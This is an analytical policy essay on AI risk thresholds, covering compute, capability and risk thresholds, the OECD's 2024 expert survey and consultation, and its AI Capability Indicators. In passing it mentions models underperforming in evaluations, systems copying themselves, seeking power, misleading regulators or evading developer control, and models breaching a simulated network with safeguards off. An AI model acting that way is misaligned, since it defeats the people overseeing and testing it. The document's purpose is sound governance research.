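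*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the more modest case that registering a model with the government is a very small burden for a developer, and that compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. This argument is persuasive for registration, but the duties the EU imposes go well beyond that.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, so that regulators examine the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The EU similarly defines its poverty line as 60% of median income. A relative threshold would keep regulators' workload stable, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. But a relative threshold would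 select the same share of models each year, however dangerous they were. Developers also could not know before training whether their models would be selected.

The EU's compute threshold is not permanent either, because the Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. Whether it should rise or fall is less clear. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so a given ability needs less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as chips get cheaper, more small developers will fall under rules meant for large ones unless the threshold rises.

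### Inference and distillation

Developers can also improve a model after training. Spending more compute on inference, which means running the trained model, often improves its answers. For example, the model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run, including fine-tuning, can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The model with 70 billion parameters would then perform like one trained with between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end is above the EU's threshold and the high end is above 10^26, but the model's official compute count would hardly change.

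Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU's, the former American and Britain's voluntary regimes, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Adding inference to the compute total would not be simple, because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how people use it as well as on the model itself. The same model could be under the limit on a laptop and over it in a data centre. The paper also describes a limit to the problem, because extra inference compute eventually stops improving a model's results. Giving 100,000 times the usual inference compute to a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might waste most of it.

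Cloud companies could look for suspicious inference as they can for large training runs, but they would have to monitor individual queries, which intrudes much more on privacy. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible controls on inference could use technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Distillation is another way around a compute limit. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes as separating a model's abilities from the original training run. Suppose the model with 405 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the tokens takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.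 The total is less than a tenth of the EU's limit, although the teacher's training compute was well above it. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

The student will rarely match its teacher at everything, but it may come close in the areas its developer cares about. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student in the example would cost about $600,000, so that rule would not cover it either.

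Developers can also start with a model that someone else has published. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

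### Capability thresholds and red lines

Capability thresholds avoid much of this trouble because they concern what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. A company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, the company must block such requests and protect the model against theft by organised criminals. The OECD's survey used "threshold" to mean the capability together with adequate mitigations, while some developers use the term for the capability alone.

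Testers check whether a model has reached a threshold by giving it sets of problems or trying to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. They also run uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others without it. A government institute or an auditor can repeat the tests if the developer gives them access, preferably to a version without safeguards.

If a model succeeds at a task in an evaluation, it has the ability being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have underperformed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause a disaster and give less attention to how likely that is. Companies may therefore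 be too strict about an ability that few criminals could use and too lax about another.

Red lines remove the option of adding safeguards and carrying on. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. As Schuett and colleagues summarise the statement of March 2024, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
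- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The first, second and last of these directly concern loss of control, which makes the list far more explicit on the subject than the OECD's ten priority risks. But the list is hard to enforce, because people can disagree about what "unduly" means, and a regulator deceived by a system will believe that the system is safe.

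The red line on cyberattacks shows how red lines and capability thresholds differ in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The tests had no active defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the results don't prove that the models could break into a well-defended company's network. If they could, the scientists' wording would prohibit the models. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber risk but still offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards.

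### A worked example of a risk threshold

A risk threshold is a direct limit on how much harm people will tolerate. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Suppose a government decides that the chance of a certain disaster, such as a deliberate epidemic, must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. It believes that people make 100 attempts a year and that each has a 1-in-10-million chance of success. The existing risk is then:

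100 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/100,000 a year

This is a tenth of the limit, so the limit allows AI to raise the chance of success at most tenfold, to one in a million per attempt. The government can now test models against its risk threshold. If uplift studies suggest that a model makes success 30 times more likely, the developer cannot release it without safeguards that bring this down to ten times or less.

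The baseline is the weak point of this calculation. If the true chance of success without AI was already one in a million, the risk would already be at the limit and no increase from AI would be permitted. Historical data can't show which figure is right, because the lower one implies one success in 100,000 years and the higher one implies one in 10,000, so fifty years without a disaster would be unsurprising in either case. The permitted increase in the chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If AI encouraged twice as many people to try, it would fall from tenfold to fivefold.

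Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting how much AI increases existing risks, such as cyberattacks. But they add that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI and, if so, whose. If each model is compared with the one before, five successive models that each raise the risk by half may all look tolerable, but together they multiply the risk by 7.6. For loss of control, there is no earlier rate of AI systems escaping to compare with, so any estimate would depend on the judgement of experts, who disagreed sharply about this risk in the OECD's own survey.

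Risk thresholds still have advantages that the other types lack. They allow a government to treat a biological danger and a digital one equally strictly, because it can express both in deaths or dollars. They also leave companies free to find the cheapest effective safeguards. However, a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates, and a regulator would need a lot of expertise to detect them. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds and should inform release decisions but not determine them. This seems right as long as risk estimates can easily be off by a factor of ten.

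### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, while one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable and requires no further action. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

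Suppose a plant has a 5-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a neighbour, and a new valve would cut this to 1 in 100,000. Over 30 years the valve would save 0.0012 lives on average, worth £2,400 if the regulator values a life at £2 million. The operator could refuse to buy the valve if it cost £1 million. If it cost £5,000, the operator would probably have to buy it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

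The principle is attractive for AI because a developer would have to keep improving its safeguards even after getting under the upper limit. Critics say the principle is vague and can make companies too cautious and discourage innovation. In AI it might also lead to too little caution. The main drawback of a safeguard is often delay, and a company in a race could consider one month's delay so damaging that almost any safeguard would look disproportionate.

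### Four ways to justify a limit

Koessler and colleagues describe three methods that regulators have used to set numerical thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues add a fourth, expert opinion.

Regulators can start from the risks people already accept in everyday life, such as driving. The comparison is not very good, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would have had no say.

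Copying another industry is more common. Many regulators use the same limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual. But the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A government could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit it wanted. Some regulators also treat a small chance of a large accident as worse than a larger chance of a small one with the same expected deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of an accident with 10 deaths but only 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so a tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold fall in probability.

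A cost-benefit analysis determines how much good an activity must do to justify its risk. Shipping regulators based their ratio of benefits to deaths on aviation, measuring benefits by company revenues. AI companies' revenues would be a poor measure because they leave out much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery.

Expert opinion is the quickest method. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommended that governments agree on interim thresholds combining dangerous abilities such as self-replication with an upper limit on training compute. It noted that radiology and food safety had also relied on expert consensus where data were scarce. But AI experts have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with. In February 2025 the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with people from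 the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, which precise probabilities can conceal. Some doubted that limits from older industries could suit such a new and general technology, while others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits.

### Laws and company frameworks in late 2026

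The EU has the most demanding compute threshold. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Andrš, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), warns companies that the AI Act may cover even models they never release. That would close an obvious gap, because a system could be dangerous even if it is used only inside the company.

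President Trump revoked the American executive order with the 10^26 threshold in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. It also adds a kind of capability threshold by requiring large developers to explain how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's voluntary code of practice similarly calls for providers to define tiers of risk by what their models can do.

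Companies' frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, rely mainly on capability thresholds. In 2023 OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do rather than by probability and harm. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

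Neither the EU nor California has set a maximum acceptable probability for a catastrophe. California's law specifies how severe a catastrophe must be but lets developers decide what probability is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to make that decision, since the public would bear most of the harm.

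## What the 2024 survey and public consultation on thresholds found

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments accepted a role in identifying thresholds for frontier AI. Their ministerial statement, as the Centre for Future Generations quotes it, refers to the point at which risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", but doesn't specify where that point lies.

According to the OECD, the co-chairs of its Expert Group offered thresholds on 25 June as an example of a policy the group could study in its second year. Some members asked for more work on them, and one proposed the wider survey of experts mentioned earlier. The OECD opened a public consultation a month later and began the survey in mid-September. The OECD's announcement of the survey shows the partner organisations only as logos, but the authorship of the results shows that the main ones were GovAI and the Oxford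 Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager directed.

### The two designs

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take the survey. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's expert network, and the other 111 were AI researchers at institutions such as Stanford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The outside researchers had a median of 2,250 citations, ranging from 110 to more than 164,000. After three deadline extensions, 166 people (43.8%) had taken part.

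Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Zero meant "neither agree nor disagree", and "I don't know" was a separate option. The mean agreement (M) is the average rating. If half the respondents somewhat agreed with a statement and half strongly agreed, M would be 1.5. Respondents could skip any statement and could explain their answers in their own words.

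The consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, three weeks longer than planned, and was open to anyone who logged in through a service such as Google or Disqus. The OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024) has six open questions about useful publications, compute thresholds, other types of threshold, ways to set and measure thresholds, requirements for systems that exceed them, and anything else the OECD should consider. The OECD counted 45 participants. Two analysts separately sorted the comments into themes and then resolved their disagreements.

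### Who should set thresholds and check them

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (M = 1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold (1.44). The three results fit together, since a company that sets its own threshold and checks its own compliance can be lenient in both.

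Respondents rejected having AI companies set thresholds alone (-1.43) or having companies set them for now and governments later (-1.03). They also disliked thresholds set by governments alone, but much less strongly (-0.42). Their favourite option was a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

Respondents were only neutral (-0.03) about a more practical arrangement, in which governments would fix the outer bounds and companies would set individual thresholds. The rules in the EU and California already work a little like this. A panel sounds fairer, but the statement left out how its members would settle disagreements.

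Respondents wanted advice from academics (1.43), civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). They were less keen to hear from the general public (0.66), and some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. The score for intergovernmental organisations is a little inflated because most of the people invited already advised one, the OECD.

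Respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking compliance. They strongly supported checks before deployment (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41), but were less keen on checks during training (0.83) and barely supported them before training (0.46). The lower support for checks before and during training is a problem for anyone worried about losing control of a system during training.

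Some of the highest scores carry little information. Respondents thought that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46), justified (1.42) and "future-proof" (1.47), but hardly anyone would argue for an unjustified threshold. "Future-proof" was also confusing, because Schuett and colleagues used it for regularly updated thresholds, but it could equally describe a threshold that never needs updating.

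### The split over training compute

Respondents agreed that there should be capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines for capabilities (1.01). They leaned only slightly towards compute thresholds (0.28). The statement on compute thresholds was also the most divisive of the 98, with a standard deviation of 0.97.

Much of the resistance was to using compute on its own. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). They moderately favoured using it to find systems that need further scrutiny (0.68). If a model exceeded a compute threshold, they thought its developer should carry out more risk assessments (0.97). Heim and Koessler make a similar case for using compute as a first filter.

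The consultation gave a similar result. Three participants thought compute thresholds were sufficient by themselves, four strongly opposed them, and 26 wanted them to complement other types of threshold.

People in the private sector were noticeably more sceptical. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements on which they differed most from everyone else:

| Statement | Private sector (M) | Others (M) |
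|---|---|---|
| Training compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 |
| Open models, whose weights are broadly available, should have separate thresholds | -0.417 | 0.515 |
| Companies should tell an independent public body when they exceed a capability threshold | 0.500 | 1.333 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 0.667 | 1.455 |
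| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 |

Self-interest may only partly explain these answers. Companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, but the private-sector respondents who agreed to be named include people from consultancies and small AI firms as well as Google and Microsoft, and most of their employers will never train a model large enough to cross the EU's threshold. Some may have shared Hooker's doubts about compute. Self-interest is harder to rule out in the fourth row, where private-sector respondents were less worried than others about how well evaluations work, because leading developers rely on evaluations in their own safety frameworks.

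The comparison is also less reliable than three decimal places suggest. The private-sector averages are all multiples of 1/12 and the others are all multiples of 1/33, so the researchers probably compared 12 people with 33 others, or perhaps 24 with 66. If there were only 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the private-sector average by a third of a point.

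Even so, the difference on compute probably isn't due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from about -1.48 to -0.43, well away from zero. The white paper prints the lower end as -0.148, but that must be an error, since the interval would then exclude the difference itself, -0.955. The gap is good evidence that the two groups of respondents disagreed, but it only weakly indicates how far companies in general disagree with everyone else.

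### Whether a risk threshold should block deployment

Respondents strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (average score 1.49). They were much less supportive of a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the threshold (0.00).

The statement proposed that exceeding a risk threshold "should not be part of a strict decision rule", so people who agreed with it opposed such a rule. An average of zero means no overall leaning, but people tend to agree with questionnaire statements, so a positive version might have shown some support for a strict rule.

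The statement also included a reason, namely that current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. Respondents might accept that reason and still want a strict rule as a precaution, but they couldn't express both views in a single rating. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of a strong opinion mainly to unreliable estimates. They may be right, since respondents agreed elsewhere that reliable methods were lacking (1.23), but the explanation was already in the questionnaire's wording, and the ratings cannot confirm it.

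Respondents' answers about the number of risk thresholds look almost contradictory. They wanted a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which no further mitigation is necessary (0.91), with companies keeping risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable (0.90). Yet they were neutral on a statement that proposed exactly this kind of two-tier system (0.02). Nearly a quarter answered "neither agree nor disagree" and another 9% did not know. Some probably wanted more than two tiers (0.50), but many seem not to have had a settled view.

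Answers about other industries show a similar tension. Respondents mildly supported basing AI risk thresholds on those for nuclear power, chemicals or aviation (0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that such thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). A person can hold both views, for instance by treating an aviation limit as a rough starting point. But the two scores also suggest that respondents were inclined to agree with anything that sounded reasonable, in which case scores between about 0.5 and 1 would be weaker evidence of support than they appear.

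Expert opinion (0.63) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) got about as much support as borrowing from other industries, while comparison with risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, got none (-0.02). The survey therefore gives no basis for choosing among the three main methods of justifying a limit.

### When companies should stop

Schuett and colleagues also asked what companies should do after exceeding each type of threshold. Support for action rose from compute thresholds to capability thresholds and again to red lines:

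| Action | Compute threshold (M) | Capability threshold (M) | Red line (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the board of directors | Not asked | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Tell an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Tell the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Pause development and deployment | Not asked | 0.83 | 1.27 |

The two averages for pausing measure slightly different things. For a capability threshold, a company would pause only if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. Red lines do not have this condition.

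Earlier in the questionnaire, respondents had rated more abstract versions of the same idea. Using red lines to decide when to pause development averaged 0.93, while capability thresholds averaged 0.50, with the second-highest disagreement in the survey. The later statements each scored about a third of a point higher. Their more concrete wording may have raised the scores, but about 20 fewer people also answered them.

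Small differences in average score between statements mean little. Schuett and colleagues describe an average of 0.50 as some agreement and 0.48 as no opinion either way. With 138 answers, three people moving one step up the scale could produce that difference.

The support for stopping at red lines is the survey's strongest result on loss of control, but it is indirect because the questionnaire did not ask separately about self-replication or any other red line on the list by Chinese and Western scientists. One respondent may have agreed while thinking of a system that copies itself, and another while thinking of one that helps design a nerve agent.

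One statement was that, as AI becomes more capable, thresholds should rely more on what a system is inclined to do and not just on what it can do. Inclination is central to loss of control, because a system that could evade its operators but never tries is much less dangerous than one that tries. Schuett and colleagues chart the responses to this statement but do not discuss them.

### What the public consultation added

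The consultation results show how many participants raised each theme, rather than how they rated it. When 11 participants raised a theme, the other 34 may have agreed with it, disagreed with it or not thought of it.

Nineteen participants valued compute as an indicator of capability that regulators can use before a system is built or released, and 12 liked that it is quantitative. But 25 said that compute is an imperfect indicator of risk, and 14 expected thresholds to become outdated quickly. One participant argued that a threshold set too low would cover too many models every year, while one set too high would become "a decorative measure". Another thought compute could help regulators focus on rich developers and spare small ones.

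Participants also suggested thresholds of other kinds:

- model capabilities together with mitigations (19 participants)
- where and how a system is used, and how many people it reaches (14)
- the probability and severity of harm (13)
- the autonomy of the system (11)
- the quality of training data (6)
- economic impact, such as the value that AI adds by automating research (5).

The second suggestion differs most from current practice. A less capable model that answers medical questions for 50 million people may do more harm than a more capable one in a laboratory, and neither a compute threshold nor a capability test would show this.

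Autonomy is the theme most relevant to loss of control. About a quarter of the participants mentioned it, although none of the OECD's six questions did. Some of them discussed it in connection with self-replicating AI systems, and three named self-replication as a red line. The survey could not have shown that participants would raise this concern unprompted, because it used fixed statements.

For systems that exceed a threshold, the most common proposals were continuous monitoring and testing (15), accountability and liability (13), and detailed mitigation measures (10). Five participants wanted third parties to evaluate systems through licensing or certification. One thought developers should notify "the board of directors, the government, and an independent public body". This closely matches the survey's wording, so it may have come from someone who took part in both the survey and the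 consultation.

Other submissions were much less detailed. The App Association's *Comments of ACT* is a one-page letter from a trade body for small technology companies. The association supported "pro-innovation governance" and urged the OECD to follow its own AI principles and its framework of roles in healthcare AI. It took no position on compute and proposed no threshold.

Anyone could take part in the consultation, but many participants were specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the group on whose behalf the OECD had launched it. Sara Hooker and Lennart Heim also took part. They had written two of the three publications that participants recommended most, so the count may include their own recommendations.

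### How reliable the figures are

The sample was not random, and the OECD's accounts of it differ. Schuett and colleagues invited people from inside and outside the OECD's network but did not report how many of each responded. In its summary of a November 2024 meeting, the OECD attributes all 166 responses to its network. That would mean none of the 111 invited outside researchers took part. This seems unlikely because the published list of respondents includes several academics of the kind Schuett and colleagues were looking for.

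About three-fifths of the respondents who gave their country lived in the United States, Britain or France, and about two-thirds were men. The sectors were more balanced, with 21% to 26% each from universities, public bodies, companies and civil society. Unlike the Expert Group's first meeting, the survey included trade unions, through the committee that represents them at the OECD. At least two respondents were OECD staff. Markus Anderljung and Heim, who co-wrote the GovAI papers in favour of thresholds, also responded.

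The number of people answering fell as the survey went on, from around 160 for the statements in the first question to between 112 and 114 for those in the last. Their reasons for stopping are unknown. If sceptics were more likely to stop, the later results, including the strong support for pausing at red lines, would overstate agreement. Four respondents complained that the format didn't suit a range of views and restricted people who disagreed with its assumptions.

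Several of the published totals don't add up:

- The white paper counts 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171 instead of 166. The percentages for gender, sector and country fit a total of 116, so the number who dropped out was probably 50.
- It gives 54 named and 111 unnamed respondents, or 165. The list has 55 entries, two of them shared by several people, so "54" looks like a slip.
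- It counts 45 participants in the consultation but lists 47. Two of them signed the App Association's letter together, which explains part of the difference.
- It says that three people took part in both exercises, but four names appear on both lists.
- It counts 79 recommended publications, in categories that add up to 78.

None of these slips changes a finding, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper as carefully as a journal would have, which is a reason to read its results with some caution.

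A more serious weakness is that the survey did not explicitly ask whether thresholds are appropriate, or for which problems. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the survey "may have implicitly suggested that thresholds are desirable" as a result. The OECD had gone further in its announcement of the consultation, stating that "Risk thresholds can help" before inviting opinions, though it also described objections to existing thresholds. Some participants still questioned the whole approach in their own words. The survey is therefore a good guide to what kind of thresholds these experts would prefer if governments adopt them, but it cannot show how many would prefer a different approach.

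### From the results to Paris

Trager, Schuett and Eunseo Choi of the OECD presented preliminary results to the Expert Group on 14 November 2024. Members raised the missing question of when, if ever, thresholds are the right tool. According to the OECD, they gave speed limits as an example of a threshold that makes sense because risk rises substantially above it. But driving becomes more dangerous gradually, and a car at 51 km/h is hardly riskier than one at 50. A speed limit is useful mainly because drivers know it in advance and the police can measure their speed. This is a better argument for compute thresholds than for risk thresholds, because nobody can measure risk directly.

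Some members also distinguished estimating the size of a risk from deciding how much risk is tolerable. A survey of experts is much weaker evidence for the second than for the first.

At the same meeting, the head of GPAI's support centre in Tokyo proposed a project to look for AI red lines in high-risk industries that were both technically achievable and politically feasible, but the group preferred to concentrate on scenarios of future AI. Thresholds had dropped out of the group's main work within a year of entering it, and according to the OECD (2025), they were not on the agenda at its next meeting, in March 2025.

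The OECD presented the results to a wider audience on 7 February 2025, at a conference linked to the AI Action Summit in Paris. It organised the session with the UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute that month. According to the programme in *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), Karine Perset, the head of the OECD's AI division, opened the session by presenting the survey. One panel, with speakers from the EU AI Office and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, then discussed whether to have thresholds at all. Another panel, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta and the British institute, discussed how to set them in practice. The institute's chief technical officer, Jade Leung, had attended the OECD's closed workshop in 2022.

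In the organisers' account of the session, participants noted that developers had mostly set thresholds for the same areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. Some saw an emerging consensus in this, while others warned of groupthink. There is much more experience of cybercrime than of harm from autonomous AI, so a standard that works for one may not suit the other. Several participants found it hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, which a government would have to do to make a risk threshold testable.

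The account ends with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a system crosses one. The consultation had included the second question six months earlier. The organisers invited researchers to send suggestions to a British government address.

### Whether the OECD has proposed a threshold since

The full results appeared on 29 August 2025, more than ten months after the survey closed. Schuett and colleagues recommended further research on how AI could cause harm, a process for creating stakeholder panels, and verification by accredited outsiders, but they did not recommend any particular threshold.

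The following month, the OECD's website published *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post in its civil society series. It supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The post argues that fines after the event cannot deter AI behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. It calls for developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within the limits, and admits that developers of current language models probably cannot. The post is far more explicit about loss of control than anything in the survey, but it carries the website's usual disclaimer and is not an OECD position.

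The G7's digital ministers issued a declaration on 29 May 2026 that also bears on thresholds (G7, 2026). They promised discussions, which would include the OECD, on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. Comparable frameworks would make it easier to agree on common thresholds, but the ministers committed only to discussing them. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* reports that the ministers also stressed the need to stay ahead of threats such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological capabilities.

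The OECD does not appear to have proposed a threshold of its own since the survey. None of the 98 statements contained a figure for compute, probability or deaths, so the OECD could not have taken a threshold from the results, and a government that accepted every finding would still have to choose the number itself.

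## The OECD's scales of AI capability

A capability threshold works only if somebody can measure what AI systems can do. The OECD's own measure, the AI Capability Indicators, comes from a project on education and jobs that is separate from its thresholds work. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes the project's two main questions: which human capabilities will be too hard for AI and robots to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education people will need as a result.

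The OECD's scales of AI capability are modelled on PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the project's long-term aim as "a PISA for AI", a set of tests to show which of the abilities people need at school and work can be reproduced by a machine.

### From human abilities to five levels

The OECD based its scales on a small number of abilities from human psychology. Labour economists often divide jobs into tasks, but the OECD chose abilities because a modern economy has thousands of tasks, and most need several skills at once. The first version covers nine abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence, which means acting independently in the physical world. The experts also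 drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out.

Human abilities also have the advantage of changing very slowly. A test designed for AI becomes useless once most systems get nearly everything right, but the top of these scales stays fixed.

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything people can do. The levels between them are meant to mark differences in kind, such as coping with an unfamiliar setting, rather than small gains in a test score. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop the scales in a five-year project. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the results, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale. The OECD published the scales in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), as a beta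 version open to comment.

The experts rated AI on each scale by the highest level at which any system performs reliably. The evidence for these ratings varies. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For manipulation, they found 11 benchmark tasks, but no benchmark that fully covers levels 4 and 5. Creativity has no comprehensive test, and for knowledge, learning and memory the experts mostly analysed how systems work instead of testing them, according to the OECD. Where evidence was missing, they relied on their own judgement. They rated both vision and creativity at level 3, although they had far more measurements for vision.

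### One step up the problem-solving scale

The scale for problem solving depends largely on how much of the work somebody has done before the system starts:

- **Level 1:** the system gets a structured problem in precise terms, such as equations.
- **Level 2:** the problem is "described using conventional domain abstractions", meaning the usual concepts of a field such as engineering.
- **Level 3:** the problem is "described in everyday terms".
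- **Level 4:** the system finds the problem itself in a complex social setting and develops an approach.
- **Level 5:** the system solves messy real-world problems that involve several fields and affect one another.

A block of flats with a water tank on the roof can illustrate levels 1 to 3. At level 1, a system solves an equation for the depth of the water. At level 2, it receives the rates at which water flows in and out, and predicts whether the tank will fill, stay steady or run dry. At level 3, a tenant complains that the shower stops on weekday mornings but works on Sundays. The system has to work out that everyone washes at the same hour before work, and that the flow rates and the size of the tank therefore matter.

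To move AI from level 2 to level 3, experts would need evidence that a system could solve such problems reliably and in several fields, such as medicine and mathematics as well as engineering. Language models could already accept problems in everyday language in 2024, but the OECD's experts found them brittle and put them at about level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. A convincing test would therefore reword the tenant's complaint, change the times or add an irrelevant detail about the lift, and check that the system still got the answer right. The experts have identified between five and ten AI benchmarks for each level, but the level descriptions contain no pass mark, so somebody still has to decide how many failures to allow.

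The OECD also describes the standard in two ways. In its chapter on method, it says that AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, but in its chapter on ratings, it requires only "most aspects". Under the stricter standard, language models would probably have received a 2 for language. They received a 3 despite their weak reasoning and their tendency to invent facts, although the same tendency helped to keep them from a 3 in problem solving.

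### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD settled the ratings in November 2024 and published them on 3 June 2025. The table's third column gives an example of a system at the rated level.

| Ability | Rating | Example | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Interpreting context well, including in languages with little data |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
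| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software | Solving problems described in everyday terms |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Refining work to suit its context, such as a wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluating its own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning continually from contact with the world |
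| Vision | 3 | Vision systems in advanced self-driving cars | Coping with large changes in lighting and in the objects themselves |
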